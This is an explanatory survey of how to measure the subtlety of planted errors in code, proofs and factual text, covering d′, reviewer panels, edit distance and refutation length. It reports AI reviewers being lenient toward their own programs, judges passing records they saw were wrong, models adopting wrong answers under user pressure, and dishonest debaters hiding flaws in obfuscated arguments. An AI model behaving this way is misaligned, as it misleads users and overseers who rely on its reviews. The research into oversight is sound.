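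| Reviewer | Wrong programs rejected | Correct programs rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 58% | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23% | 8% | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11% | 3% | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 2% | 0.5 |

GPT-6 Astra had by far the best hit rate but could barely tell wrong programs from correct ones. It rejected the wrong program and accepted the correct version in 8.6% of pairs. Together with the rates in the table, this means it gave both programs the same verdict in about 84% of pairs. Its verdicts apparently depended much more on the request than on whether the program worked. Claude Opus 5.5 caught twice as many wrong programs as Claude Opus 5, but only because it rejected programs more readily.

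### Measuring sensitivity in practice

Estimating d′ reliably takes many items. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) proposes planted errors as a way to test whether people can still check work without their usual automated tools. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 flawed and 100 clean items give a standard error of about 0.25 when reviewers catch half of the errors and raise false alarms on 5% of clean items. With 400 clean items, the standard error falls to 0.16. Extra clean items help because false alarms are rare, which makes z(false-alarm rate) hard to estimate precisely.

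A test with 100 items of each kind is enough to distinguish the careful reviewer from the suspicious one, because their d′ values differ by 1.12. If two reviewers had values near 1.9 that differed by only 0.3, the test would require more than 500 items of each kind for the difference to exceed the usual 95% margin.

The formula also assumes that reviewers' suspicion varies as much for flawed items as for sound ones. Experimenters can check this by asking reviewers how confident they are and calculating the hit and false-alarm rates at several confidence thresholds. If z(hit rate) plotted against z(false-alarm rate) gives a line with a slope of 1, the assumption holds. Gan and Gan recommend a different index if the slope is not 1.

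It is better to calculate d′ from the verdicts alone and report separately whether the reviewer located the error. A reviewer who complains about a random line in 30% of all programs, each ten lines long, rejects 30% of the flawed programs and 30% of the sound ones, so d′ is 0, as it should be for guessing. But only one complaint in ten about the flawed programs identifies the planted error. If the experimenter counts only those complaints as hits, the hit rate is 3% and d′ is −1.36, as though the reviewer did worse than guessing. Chen and colleagues kept the two measures separate, and found that 98% of the correct rejections named the requirement that the recommendation had broken.

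Another way to deal with differences in suspicion is to show reviewers a flawed item and a sound one and make them choose. Guessing is then right 50% of the time, and d′ is √2 times z(share of correct choices), so 76% correct corresponds to a d′ of 1. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the working solution from a pair of competition programs, without running either. The two solutions were written separately. If one had been a copy of the other with a planted error, the contractors could have gone straight to the line that differed.

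### What human panels find

For code, the best-known human panel is probably the one that McAleese and colleagues compared with their AI critics in 2024. The reviewers came from the same pool as the contractors who had inserted bugs into ChatGPT's programs. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code and consult manuals, but they caught far fewer of the bugs than the AI critics did. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in the contractors' knowledge, such as of particular Python libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs. A low panel share can therefore reflect the panel's effort as much as the difficulty of the error.

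The planted bugs were harder to catch than the natural bugs in ordinary ChatGPT output, but a person had already caught every natural bug in the comparison. The comparison left out natural bugs that nobody had noticed, which may have been the subtlest, so it doesn't show that planted bugs are subtler than natural ones.

For factual text, in *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited doctoral students to check AI-written research reports in their own specialities. A quarter of the claims they checked were hidden tests with known answers. Some of these were unsupported claims, which the researchers made by altering genuine sentences, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The students knew the tests existed and that their full pay depended on passing them. Without assistance, they judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

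This figure is an accuracy, not a detection rate. Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 were altered and 23 were supported, so a student who called every claim unsupported would have scored 84%. The students got 87 right. Their detection rate was therefore between 53% (64 of the 120 altered claims, if they got all 23 supported claims right) and 73% (87 of 120, if they got none of the supported claims right). We can't calculate d′ without the exact rate.

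The students apparently missed these errors rather than disputing that they were errors. When the researchers later revealed the hidden claims and how they had made them, the students agreed with 99.3% of the answers. Accuracy on the hidden claims also rose sharply, to 90.9%, after three rounds in which the students weighed AI agents' verdicts and evidence, although some of the gain may have come from seeing the same claims repeatedly.

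Only one specialist checked each claim, so the experiment measures how hard the set was but not how subtle any single error was. Huang and colleagues argue that larger panels are impractical for such material. In a pilot, specialists in one area of language model research were often slower and less accurate on a report about a neighbouring area. Second reviewers also tended to defer to the main one, which increased agreement but not accuracy. There may not be ten equally qualified experts on a sufficiently specialised fact.

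Experiments on manuscripts have had much larger panels. Godlee (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers*, added eight errors to a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 returned a review. They found two of the errors on average, or about 25%. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. In Schroter's experiment, reviewers found 29–33% of the major errors on average. According to *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing*, no reviewer in several experiments of this kind found every error.

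Averages like these don't show how subtle each error was. Godlee's reviewers would have found two of the eight errors on average if 25% of them had found each error, but also if 45% had found each of four errors and 5% had found each of the other four. The people who never replied are also a problem, since they may have been less thorough than those who did. We also can't calculate d′, because a complaint about something other than a planted error may be about a real fault in the original paper rather than a false alarm.

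Results from panels of mathematicians are harder to find. Mathematicians can disagree about whether a proof with a missing step is wrong or merely brief, so a planted error should make the conclusion false. The lost root does this when a and b differ, because substituting x = a into the equation gives zero on both sides, which proves that the solution has left out a root. A panel member who notices this has shown that the answer is wrong but may not have traced the error to the division by x − a. The experimenter has to decide beforehand whether showing that the answer is wrong counts as finding the error. The same question arises when a programmer runs a test that fails but can't say which line is at fault.

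### How extra guesses raise the share

Reviewers allowed to flag several passages are more likely to include the one with the error. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to make 713 flawed versions of machine learning papers, each with one inserted error that undermined a central claim. Five models then listed up to ten suspicious passages in each paper, most serious first. The table shows how often the error was among the top one, three, six or ten passages.

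| Model | 1 guess | 3 guesses | 6 guesses | 10 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 30.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 28.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 21.5% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 20.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.4% | 19.8% |

GPT 5 finds more than four times as many errors with ten guesses as with one, so the same errors look much easier when more guesses are allowed. The number of guesses also changes how the models rank. Grok 4 finds more errors than DeepSeek Reasoner when each has one guess, but with ten guesses DeepSeek Reasoner finds 50% more errors than Grok 4.

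Some of the increase would happen even if the models didn't understand the paper. If a paper has 100 passages and one contains the error, a random guess succeeds 1% of the time and ten different guesses succeed 10% of the time. Xi and colleagues limited the length of each passage so that a model couldn't succeed by quoting half the paper. They did not include unaltered papers, so they couldn't measure a false-alarm rate. McAleese and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in code, where critiques that made more claims caught more bugs but also contained more nitpicks and invented problems.

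The shares from two panels are comparable only if both panels had the same number of guesses. Allowing one guess is the strictest rule, but it penalises a reviewer who reports a real flaw in the original text instead of the planted error.

### The circularity objection

Panel shares seem to make it easy to compare domains. An experimenter could choose code errors that half of a panel of programmers finds, and mathematical errors that half of a panel of mathematicians finds. The two sets would then be equally subtle, and any difference in detection rates would be due to the reviewers.

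One objection is that this result is circular for anyone who resembles the panels. Similar programmers will catch about half of the errors in code, and similar mathematicians about half of those in mathematics, because the experimenter chose errors that about half of each panel found. The matching rates don't show that programmers and mathematicians are equally good reviewers. If programmers became more careless, the experimenter would choose more obvious errors in code, and both rates would still be about 50%.

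Matched sets are useful only for testing reviewers who differ from the panels. If an AI system catches 70% of the errors in code and 40% of those in mathematics, it has done better than the programmers and worse than the mathematicians. This result compares the system with two groups of people, so it could mean that the system is better at code or that the mathematicians were more skilled than the programmers.

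Keeping the calibration panel out of the test, the usual reply to this objection, stops the same luck from counting twice, but the comparison remains circular for reviewers similar to the panel. If exactly five of ten panel members found each chosen error, new reviewers might still catch 40% or 60%, which would reveal that luck had influenced the choice. But if the new reviewers come from the same population as the panel, their expected rates will still be roughly equal in both domains.

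A separate panel is also useful only if errors that are hard for the panel are hard for other reviewers. Xi and colleagues' results suggest that this is partly true. They discarded errors that seemed too easy or that the model that inserted them could find again, which left 39% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors and only 7% of GPT 5's. All five models did worse on the GPT 5 set than on the Gemini set. With ten guesses, DeepSeek Reasoner found 28% of GPT 5's errors and 39% of Gemini's, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 16% and 25%. The harsher selection probably contributed, although GPT 5 may also have written subtler errors.

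GPT 5 found 31% of the errors that it had missed during selection. The second time, the scoring was more lenient and the model read a PDF instead of the source file. Still, one miss is a poor guide to whether the same reviewer will miss the error again.

Difficulty can also depend on who made the error. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the three GPT models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong programs but only 37–52% of those by other agents, even though they weren't told who wrote each program. If a panel consisted only of the model that planted the errors, the errors would look much subtler than they are to others. The GPT models also rejected far fewer of their own correct programs, so they were mostly more lenient towards their own code rather than worse at judging it.

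Selecting errors that one reviewer misses biases a comparison against that reviewer. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to check that an AI critic missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts, but the human reviewers faced no such selection. This could have explained a result in which the humans caught more bugs. The AI critics caught more, so the selection can't explain the critics' lead.

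## The size of the change that made the error

Measuring search times and panel shares takes a lot of expert time. But an experimenter who plants an error already has the correct copy and the flawed one, and a computer can measure how much they differ. If smaller changes were always harder to notice, the size of the difference would measure subtlety without any reviewers.

### Counting the edits

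The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The Russian mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein introduced it to compare sent and received messages on noisy channels, according to *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection* (2025).

A computer works it out from shorter pieces of the texts. If E(m, n) is the distance between the first m characters of one text and the first n of the other, then

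E(m, n) = min{E(m − 1, n − 1) + s, E(m − 1, n) + 1, E(m, n − 1) + 1}

The three terms stand for keeping or substituting a character, deleting one, and inserting one. The value of s is 0 if the two characters match and 1 if they don't. The calculation starts from E(m, 0) = m and E(0, n) = n.

Counting characters works badly for code. Renaming a variable from `n` to `number_of_bookings` takes 17 insertions at each occurrence, although a programmer would call the whole renaming one change. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, therefore count tokens, the units that a programming language recognises, such as names, operators and brackets. The renaming then counts as one substitution for each place where the name occurs. They also divide by the length of the longer program, so that the same edit counts for less in a longer one.

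A third version compares syntax trees, which show how the parts of a program fit together. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Zhang–Shasha tree distance, which counts the nodes that must be inserted, deleted or relabelled to turn one tree into the other. Removing the brackets from `(a + b) * c` deletes two characters and changes what gets multiplied. The tree distance is three, because one node is relabelled, one is deleted and one is inserted.

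The table gives the distances for the three running examples.

| Error | Sound version | Flawed version | Characters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking error | `start2 < end1` | `start2 <= end1` | 1 | 1 |
| Lost root | Cancel x − a if x ≠ a. So x = b or x = a. | Cancel x − a. So x = b. | 18 | 8 |
| Curie date | 1911 | 1912 | 1 | 1 |

These numbers are exact and easy to compute, and the experimenter can determine them before anyone reviews the items. But the value for the lost root depends on how the correct solution is written. If that solution had factorised the equation instead of cancelling, the distance would be larger, even though reviewers would see the same flawed text. Correcting only the final answer takes five characters, by adding " or a" at the end.

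The measure also produces many ties. Zhu and colleagues inserted small bugs into 400 Python programs. Editing one token was enough to repair half of the programs, and editing two was enough for 92%. Yet language models repaired 87% of the programs with an altered slice (the part of a list that a program selects) and only 71% of those with an altered sort order. This suggests that bugs of nearly the same size can differ quite a bit in difficulty, though the evidence is indirect because repairing a bug takes more than finding it.

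### The size of the effect

A small edit can have a large effect. *A Semantic Model of Program Faults* (Offutt and Hayes, 1995) defines a separate size for each. The syntactic size of a fault is the fewest tokens or statements that need changing to make the program correct. Its semantic size is the share of possible inputs for which the program gives a wrong result.

One of their examples is a loop that subtracts 1 from every number in a list when it should add 1. The fault is one token long, but the result is wrong every time. Calculating the mean instead of the median takes a longer edit, but the result is still right for some lists, such as 1, 2, 3. Some edits introduce no error, such as replacing `start1 < end2` with `end2 > start1`, which changes three tokens.

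The booking error has a semantic size of 4% if bookings last one hour and start on the hour. Each of the two bookings can start at any of 24 hours, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 pairs. The function fails only if the second booking starts exactly when the first one ends. The first can then start at any hour from 0 to 22, so 23 of the 576 pairs fail. A tester who tries pairs at random needs 576/23 ≈ 25 tries on average to find a failing pair, and 74 tries for a 95% chance of finding one.

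If bookings can start at any minute, only 1,380 of 2,073,600 pairs fail, or about one in 1,500. The code and the error are the same, but random testing takes 60 times as long. In a real calendar, where people often book back-to-back meetings, the share of pairs that fail could be well above 4%. Offutt and Hayes would ideally weight the inputs by how often they occur in use. Even then, semantic size measures only how hard the error is to find by random testing. A programmer who reads the code or tests the boundary may find it much sooner.

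A small edit can have a large effect. Offutt and Hayes ran 500 random tests on each mutant of ten programs, where a mutant is a copy with one small automatic change. The average mutant failed about a third of the tests or more. They also report on 55 faults that Offutt and a colleague had planted by hand in C++ programs. At least 80% of the test cases detected each of 15 faults, while at most 10% detected each of 26 others. Offutt and Hayes considered the 15 easily detected faults nearly useless for an experiment.

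*Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults* (Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues, 2023) generated a large number of artificial faults and compared them with 592 real faults in Java programs. The correlation between how much an artificial fault looked like a real one and whether it failed the same tests was below 0.1. The study measured the resemblance between two faults rather than the size of one, but it also suggests that the text of a fault is a poor guide to its behaviour.

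### Effects in proofs and factual claims

We can count the inputs on which a program fails, but it is less clear what to count in a proof. Suppose that a and b in the lost-root example are whole numbers from 1 to 10. The answer x = b is incomplete whenever a and b differ, so it is incomplete for 90 of the 100 equations. We could also count values of x. The solution claims that any x satisfying the equation equals b, which is false only when x = a and a differs from b. If x also runs from 1 to 10, the claim fails for 90 of the 1,000 combinations of a, b and x, or 9%.

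A pupil who checks the answer by substituting x = b into the equation finds that it works every time, so the failure rate is 0%. The semantic size of the same error is therefore 90%, 9% or 0%, depending on what the reviewer tries. An invalid step can also lead to a true conclusion, and then testing the conclusion would never reveal the flaw.

A single factual claim has no inputs, so one substitute is to measure how far the claim is from the truth. Changing 1911 to 1912 or to 1811 replaces one digit, but the first edit moves Curie's prize by a year and the second moves it to 56 years before she was born. *MindCopilot* (2026) makes a similar point about a temperature changed from 273 K to 298 K, which takes two substitutions but is the difference between freezing and a warm room.

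Another substitute is the number of other statements that the false claim contradicts, which is similar to counting failed tests. If the biography also says that the first prize came in 1903 and the second eight years later, a reader can work out that 1912 is wrong. But if the biography mentions the date only once, the error scores zero, even though a reader could find it by checking an encyclopaedia. Neither substitute is a proportion, so neither can be compared with the 4% for the booking error.

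### Whether bigger changes are easier to find

There is some evidence that errors with bigger effects are easier to find. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) showed twelve people with teaching experience an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, from 1 to 5. The researchers had moved 26 of the ratings by two to four points. The experts disagreed with 29% of the ratings moved by two points, 41% of those moved by three and 55% of those moved by four, compared with 10% of the sound ratings. These rates give d′ values of 0.73, 1.05 and 1.41, so sensitivity rose by about a third of a unit with each extra point.

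Edit distance would not show this trend, because changing a 5 to a 3 and changing it to a 1 both replace one character. The trend rests on only 26 errors, and part of it may come from differences between the videos. A rating can be off by four points only if the AI originally gave the video a 1 or a 5, and such videos are probably easier to judge than middling ones.

The size of the edit has a much weaker record as a measure of subtlety. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) made four altered versions of each of 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems. They changed one number in the middle, deleted the last quarter of the reasoning but kept the answer, changed only the final answer, or replaced the correct answer with the same wrong number wherever it occurred. Three AI judges then reviewed every version. The table shows the share of solutions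 that each judge did not accept.

| Change to the correct solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 7% | 2% | 10% |
| One number in the middle | 7% | 2% | 8% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 15% | 8% | 13% |
| Final answer only | 82% | 66% | 29% |
| Same wrong answer throughout | 75% | 46% | 38% |

Replacing the answer throughout is a larger edit than replacing it once, yet V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 caught it less often. When only the number at the end is wrong, it contradicts the line above it, and a judge can notice this without doing any mathematics. Replacing the number everywhere removes that contradiction. Similarly, if a biography gives the date of Curie's prize three times, changing all three dates would be harder to catch than changing one.

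R1-distill showed the opposite pattern, and it isn't clear why. It was also the least consistent judge. When it reviewed the same unaltered solution three times, it gave conflicting verdicts in 22% of cases.

The deletions were by far the largest edits, usually thousands of tokens long, but they raised the rejection rates by only 3 to 8 percentage points. Changing a single number in the middle did not raise the rejection rates above the false-alarm rates, however large the change. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps used those numbers, so some of these errors may have had little effect on the argument. The size of the numerical change did matter when a wrong answer was repeated throughout. Qwen3.6 rejected 29% of these answers when they were within 1% of the correct value and 74% when they were more than twice the correct value.

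Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, compared smaller and larger rewrites more directly. They replaced one step in each of 450 correct solutions with a step that didn't follow, and asked AI judges whether the new step followed. One judge, o4-mini, caught 93% of the steps in which only a number had changed and 95% of those in which an operator had changed. It caught 91% of the minor rewrites but only 81% of the moderate ones, which kept between half and four-fifths of the original text. It caught all of the major rewrites, but there were only five. Larger edits were therefore not steadily easier for this judge to catch. It did better on steps with more mathematical symbols, perhaps because it could check them against earlier lines.

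Omissions are a particular problem for edit distance, because deleting a long passage is a large edit but leaves no incorrect text to find. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 errors in records of AI agents that looked up patients' data and placed medical orders. Six AI judges reviewed the flawed records and their sound counterparts, and Ghafouri subtracted the share of sound records they flagged from the share of flawed ones. With the full record in view, the difference was 83 to 93 percentage points for a wrong patient, dose, unit or code. It was on average 22 points lower for missing actions than for wrong patients, doses and units, even though skipping a laboratory check removes an entire request and a tenfold overdose can be one extra zero.

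The hardest errors of all, however, were clinical values the agent had misreported, with a difference of only 45 points. Ghafouri read 40 of the verdicts that called a record safe, and in nine of them the judge had noticed that the value contradicted the record but passed it anyway. Some of these errors were apparently easy to see, but the judges didn't rate them as unsafe.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) found that slightly fewer AI reviewers caught a security flaw when the change containing it had more lines. But those lines include all the sound code around the flaw, so the result probably reflects the length of the item more than the size of the error.

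### Where edit distance is useful

Edit distance fails as a measure of subtlety, even within one domain, because it compares the flawed text with an original that the reviewer normally never sees. Someone reading "1912" can't tell whether the writer changed one digit or replaced the whole paragraph. They can notice the error only if the text conflicts with something they know or can check.

The size of a change predicts people's judgments much better when they can see both versions. Zhu and colleagues showed experienced developers pairs of repairs to the same program and asked which was easier to review. Among the pairs with a clear majority, the developers chose the repair with the smaller edit distance 95% of the time. But they were judging visible changes, so the result is only weak evidence about finding a hidden error.

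An experimenter can also use edit distance to control for traces of tampering. If only the flawed copies contain edits, reviewers may react to an awkward join or a change of style and be credited with finding the error. Taşaltı and colleagues' deletions left a visible break in the text, which could explain part of the small rise in rejections. One remedy is to make harmless edits of about the same size to the sound copies. In the Curie biography, changing "judgement" to "judgment" is a one-character edit, as is the wrong date. Ghafouri included 60 harmless edits of this kind, such as reordered fields or an extra zero after a decimal, and found that they made little difference to the judges' verdicts.

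Edit distance can also help with scoring. Xi and colleagues used a word-level version to decide whether a passage a model flagged in a paper matched the one with the planted error. They divided the distance by the length of the longer passage and subtracted the result from 1, so identical passages score 1 and passages with no words in common score 0. They also had a language model judge the match, since a reviewer can describe an error correctly without quoting the same words.

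## The number of reasoning steps that expose the error

Some errors directly contradict something a reviewer knows or can look up, while others lead to a contradiction only after several steps of reasoning. An experimenter can therefore measure subtlety by the shortest refutation length, the number of steps in the shortest argument that shows the item is wrong.

This length depends on the false claim, not just on the task. Suppose that three people live in a row of three houses, numbered from the left, with one person in each. The puzzle has three clues:

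1. The Swede lives in the first house.
2. The Dane lives immediately to the right of the Swede.
3. The dog lives in the third house.

Some wrong answers to a puzzle take more reasoning steps to expose than others. In one puzzle with three clues, the Dane must live in the second house. The answer "the first house" contradicts clue 1 directly. "The third house" is consistent with each clue separately, so a reader has to combine clues 1 and 2 to rule it out. Ruling out "the Dane owns the dog" takes all three clues.

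### A certified count of clues

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, made this measure exact for puzzles of this kind. For a set of clues C and a false answer a, they define

min_k(a) = min{|S| : S ⊆ C, and S together with a is contradictory}

In words, min_k is the fewest clues that rule out the answer. It is 1, 2 and 3 for the three wrong answers above.

The puzzles have between 5 and 33 clues, and a computer verified the smallest number of clues needed to contradict each false answer. If that number is 8, the proof gives eight clues that contradict the answer and shows that no seven clues do. For numbers up to 12, the computer tried all the smaller sets, as many as 11.6 million for one question. For 16, the researchers used an indirect proof. They listed groups of clues such that deleting any one group makes the false answer possible. A refutation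 must use at least one clue from every group, since otherwise it would still work after the deletion. No set of 15 clues includes one from every group, so a refutation needs at least 16.

The clues counted are premises, and an argument can have more steps than premises. If each step combines two statements, combining k clues with the false answer takes at least k steps, so the clue count is a lower limit on the length of the argument.

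Yang and colleagues wrote two questions about each of twelve puzzles. In the shallow question, one clue is enough to refute a particular wrong answer. In the deep question, refuting it takes 4, 8, 12 or 16 clues, with three puzzles at each level. Eight language models answered with their reasoning mode switched off, and a simulated user then insisted on the wrong answer in three further messages. The table shows how often models that didn't give the wrong answer at first endorsed it at the end.

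| What refutes the wrong answer | Wrong answer adopted |
|---|---|
| Recalling a well-established fact | 1.3% |
| One clue | 6.4% |
| 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| 12 or 16 clues only | 48.0% |

Every model gave in more often on the deep questions than on the shallow ones, by 7 to 43 percentage points. Both questions came with the same clues, so puzzle length can't explain this gap. The rise from 4 clues to 16 is harder to interpret because the puzzles with more clues were also larger.

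Deep questions are harder to solve, and wrong answers to them are harder to refute. To separate these effects, the researchers also used systems of equations with up to eight unknowns. These take a lot of work to solve, but substituting a wrong solution into a single equation usually exposes it. The models adopted wrong solutions in about 6% of these conversations, roughly the same as for shallow puzzles. GPT-5.6 Luna solved none of the systems, yet it endorsed the wrong solution at the end of only 1.2% of conversations. It had endorsed the wrong solution at some point in 27.6%.

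With maximum reasoning, the rate of giving in on deep questions fell from 12.5% to zero for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 19.2% to zero for Claude Sonnet 5. Missing data exaggerate the second drop, because some of Claude's replies on the largest puzzles exceeded the length limit. Among conversations that finished under both settings, Claude's rate fell by 7.8 points.

These figures measure how often models gave in to a user, not how often they detected an error in review. The user kept repeating one specific wrong answer, so the models never had to search an item for a flaw. A model that didn't give in may have refuted the wrong answer or just trusted its own. On deep questions, models gave in 3.5% of the time when they could reliably solve them and 35.5% of the time when they couldn't.

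An experimenter could turn the puzzles into a detection test by giving reviewers one answer per puzzle, either right or wrong. Showing more of the solution can make the refutation shorter. A completely filled-in grid wouldn't work, because any error in it would directly break at least one clue or rule.

### Counting steps in code, mathematics and facts

In code, a refutation is an input on which the program fails, together with the trace, the sequence of operations that leads to the wrong output. For the booking error, a pair of bookings from 9 to 10 and from 10 to 11 is such an input. The reader works out that 9 < 11 and 10 <= 10 are both true, so the function reports a clash. But the second booking starts when the first ends, so there is no clash.

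A mathematical error can be exposed by finding a counterexample to the conclusion or an invalid step in the argument. For the lost root, the counterexample is x = a, provided that a and b differ, and the invalid step is cancelling x − a. Knowing that the answer is wrong may not help much in finding the invalid step. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), language models struggled to locate the first mistake in a student's solution even when they were given a correct solution.

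For factual claims, an experimenter can count the sources that a reader has to combine. *HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) contains about 26,000 claims that each take two, three or four Wikipedia articles to check. According to one claim, the Ford Fusion was introduced for model year 2006, and the Rookie of the Year in the 1997 season of CART, an American racing series, drives it in NASCAR. One article identifies the rookie as Patrick Carpentier, another covers his car, and a third gives the model year.

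Jiang and colleagues ran a simple word-matching search that returned 100 articles per claim. The results included all the necessary articles for 80% of two-article claims, 39% of three-article claims and 16% of four-article claims. But when people received the right articles, they judged 93%, 88% and 87% of the claims correctly. The human test used only 100 claims, so the small decline could be due to chance. Extra sources apparently made the evidence much harder to find but only slightly harder to judge, if at all. *Navigating the Noisy Crowd* (2024) uses the same article counts as levels of complexity, but its systems received the articles in advance, which removes much of the difficulty.

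The article count is also a poor guide to refutation length, because it is the number of articles that support the claim when it is true. If someone changed 2006 to 2007 in the claim about the Ford Fusion, the article on the car alone would refute it. Other false claims need more evidence than the count suggests. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a claim that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director. Evidence that Bale made a film with an English director that year doesn't refute the claim, because he could also have made one with an American director. A reader would need a complete list of Bale's films from 2010. Annotators disagreed so often about whether such claims were refuted or just unproven that the researchers merged the two labels.

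The next table scores the three running examples, counting each calculation, comparison or look-up as one step.

| Error | Reviewer and tools | Shortest refutation | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking error | Programmer, reading only | Evaluate two comparisons, then apply the definition of an overlap | 3 |
| Booking error | Programmer who can run tests | Run the failing input, then apply the definition | 2 |
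| Lost root | Mathematics teacher with pen and paper | Substitute x = a, then see that the answer omits it | 2 |
| Curie date | Historian with an encyclopaedia | Look up the year, then compare | 2 |
| Curie date | Historian who has no reference works and doesn't know the year | None | – |

The measure barely distinguishes between the errors that a reviewer can refute. The Curie date had the longest illustrative search time, 5.3 minutes, because the historian had to check other claims first, but refuting it takes only two steps.

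### How large a step is

The number of steps depends on what the reviewer already knows. Suppose an item contains the false claim that 4003 is the sum of two square numbers. A mathematician who knows that such a sum never leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 can refute the claim with one division. A reader who doesn't know this rule can prove it first, which makes the refutation about four steps long. Even squares leave a remainder of 0 and odd squares leave 1, so the sum of two squares leaves 0, 1 or 2. A reader who doesn't think of remainders may have to try all 64 squares from 0² to 63².

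Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, met the same problem when they had people debate physics questions in front of a judge. Experts could use their concepts to make much shorter arguments than any that a layperson could check step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* raises a similar concern about AI systems. A computation may be short in steps that an AI can judge, but impractically long in steps that a person can judge.

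An experimenter can make the counts more repeatable by listing the facts and lemmas that a refutation may cite. This helps within one domain, but it doesn't show that looking up a date takes as much reasoning as evaluating a comparison or citing a theorem. Even within code, what counts as one step can be arbitrary. If a loop fails on its millionth iteration, the trace has millions of steps, unless the reviewer may summarise the first 999,999 iterations in one step.

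Like the panel share, the number of steps ranks errors by subtlety but doesn't measure how much subtler one error is than another. In Yang and colleagues' puzzles, GLM-5.2 adopted 13% of the wrong answers that took four clues to refute and 67% of those that took eight. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted close to none of the wrong answers that took up to eight clues to refute, and 30% of those that took twelve.

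Outside such puzzles, it is also hard to prove that a refutation is the shortest. Any refutation the experimenter finds gives an upper limit on the number of steps, because someone else may find a shorter one later.

### Short refutations that are hard to find

Java's standard absolute-value function for 32-bit integers returns a negative result for one of about 4.3 billion possible inputs. It returns −2,147,483,648 unchanged because the largest positive number that fits into 32 bits is 2,147,483,647. One run with this input exposes the error, so the refutation is as short as the one for the booking error. But random testing needs about 25 tries on average to expose the booking error and about 4.3 billion to expose this one. A programmer who knows about the limit can try this input first.

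Refutation length leaves out the inputs, inferences and sources a reviewer may have to try before finding one that exposes the error. It is closer to measuring how hard an error is to confirm once someone has reported it.

Several experiments suggest that confirming an error is easier than finding it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) showed that language models of the time often failed to find mistakes in a chain of reasoning, even unambiguous ones. When the researchers told the models where the mistake was, they did better on all five kinds of task.

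In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared the two tasks using one model, gpt-oss-120b, on solutions to research-level mathematics problems. They measured the chance that the model rates a random bad case as more suspicious than a random good one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The model scored 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging whether one proposed error was real and serious. The second task may have been easier partly because some of the proposed errors were obviously imaginary.

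It is fairer to compare how many flawed solutions the model rejected in total. Nie and colleagues built a system that divides a solution into parts, has the model propose errors in each part, and then has it check each proposal separately. With false alarms limited to 5%, the system rejected 58% of the flawed solutions, compared with 36% when the model voted 16 times on the whole solution. The system also did better when both methods used the same amount of text. But according to Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, the test had only 59 flawed and 35 sound solutions, so the 5% limit allowed just one false alarm.

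Nie and colleagues' system has also found errors that other checks missed. Liu describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Twelve rounds of checks by AI systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, found no error in the draft. The system then found one while running on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Liu worked on both the proof and the system, so this isn't an independent test. In eleven mathematical preprints from OpenAI, the system found mistakes that the company's own models had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

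The evidence about people is less direct. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, had 32 graduates work on multiple-choice questions in school mathematics. They answered 66% correctly alone, 83% when they compared two other people's solutions, and 91% when they also had two critiques of those solutions. All three tasks took about 15 minutes. But participants had more worked material at each stage, which could explain much of the gain. A majority vote among five people who answered alone was right 82% of the time.

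Confirming errors can still be slow. Reviewers in Tufano and colleagues' study, for example, saved no time when they had a correct list of the planted issues.

### Long arguments in which no step looks wrong

Sometimes nobody can point to the flaw in an argument, even though everyone involved knows the conclusion is false. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could often create this situation, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. The debater starts with a false answer and looks for a sub-claim that would support it and has about a 50% chance of being true anyway. The debater then defends that sub-claim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has assumed enough false claims to support almost any answer.

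The honest debater can reply only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, which is also true of many sound arguments. If an argument has 100 independent steps and each is 99% likely to be right, there is a 37% chance that all of them are right. If each is 99.9% likely to be right, the chance is 90%. A judge who can't distinguish 99% from 99.9% can't tell which argument to trust.

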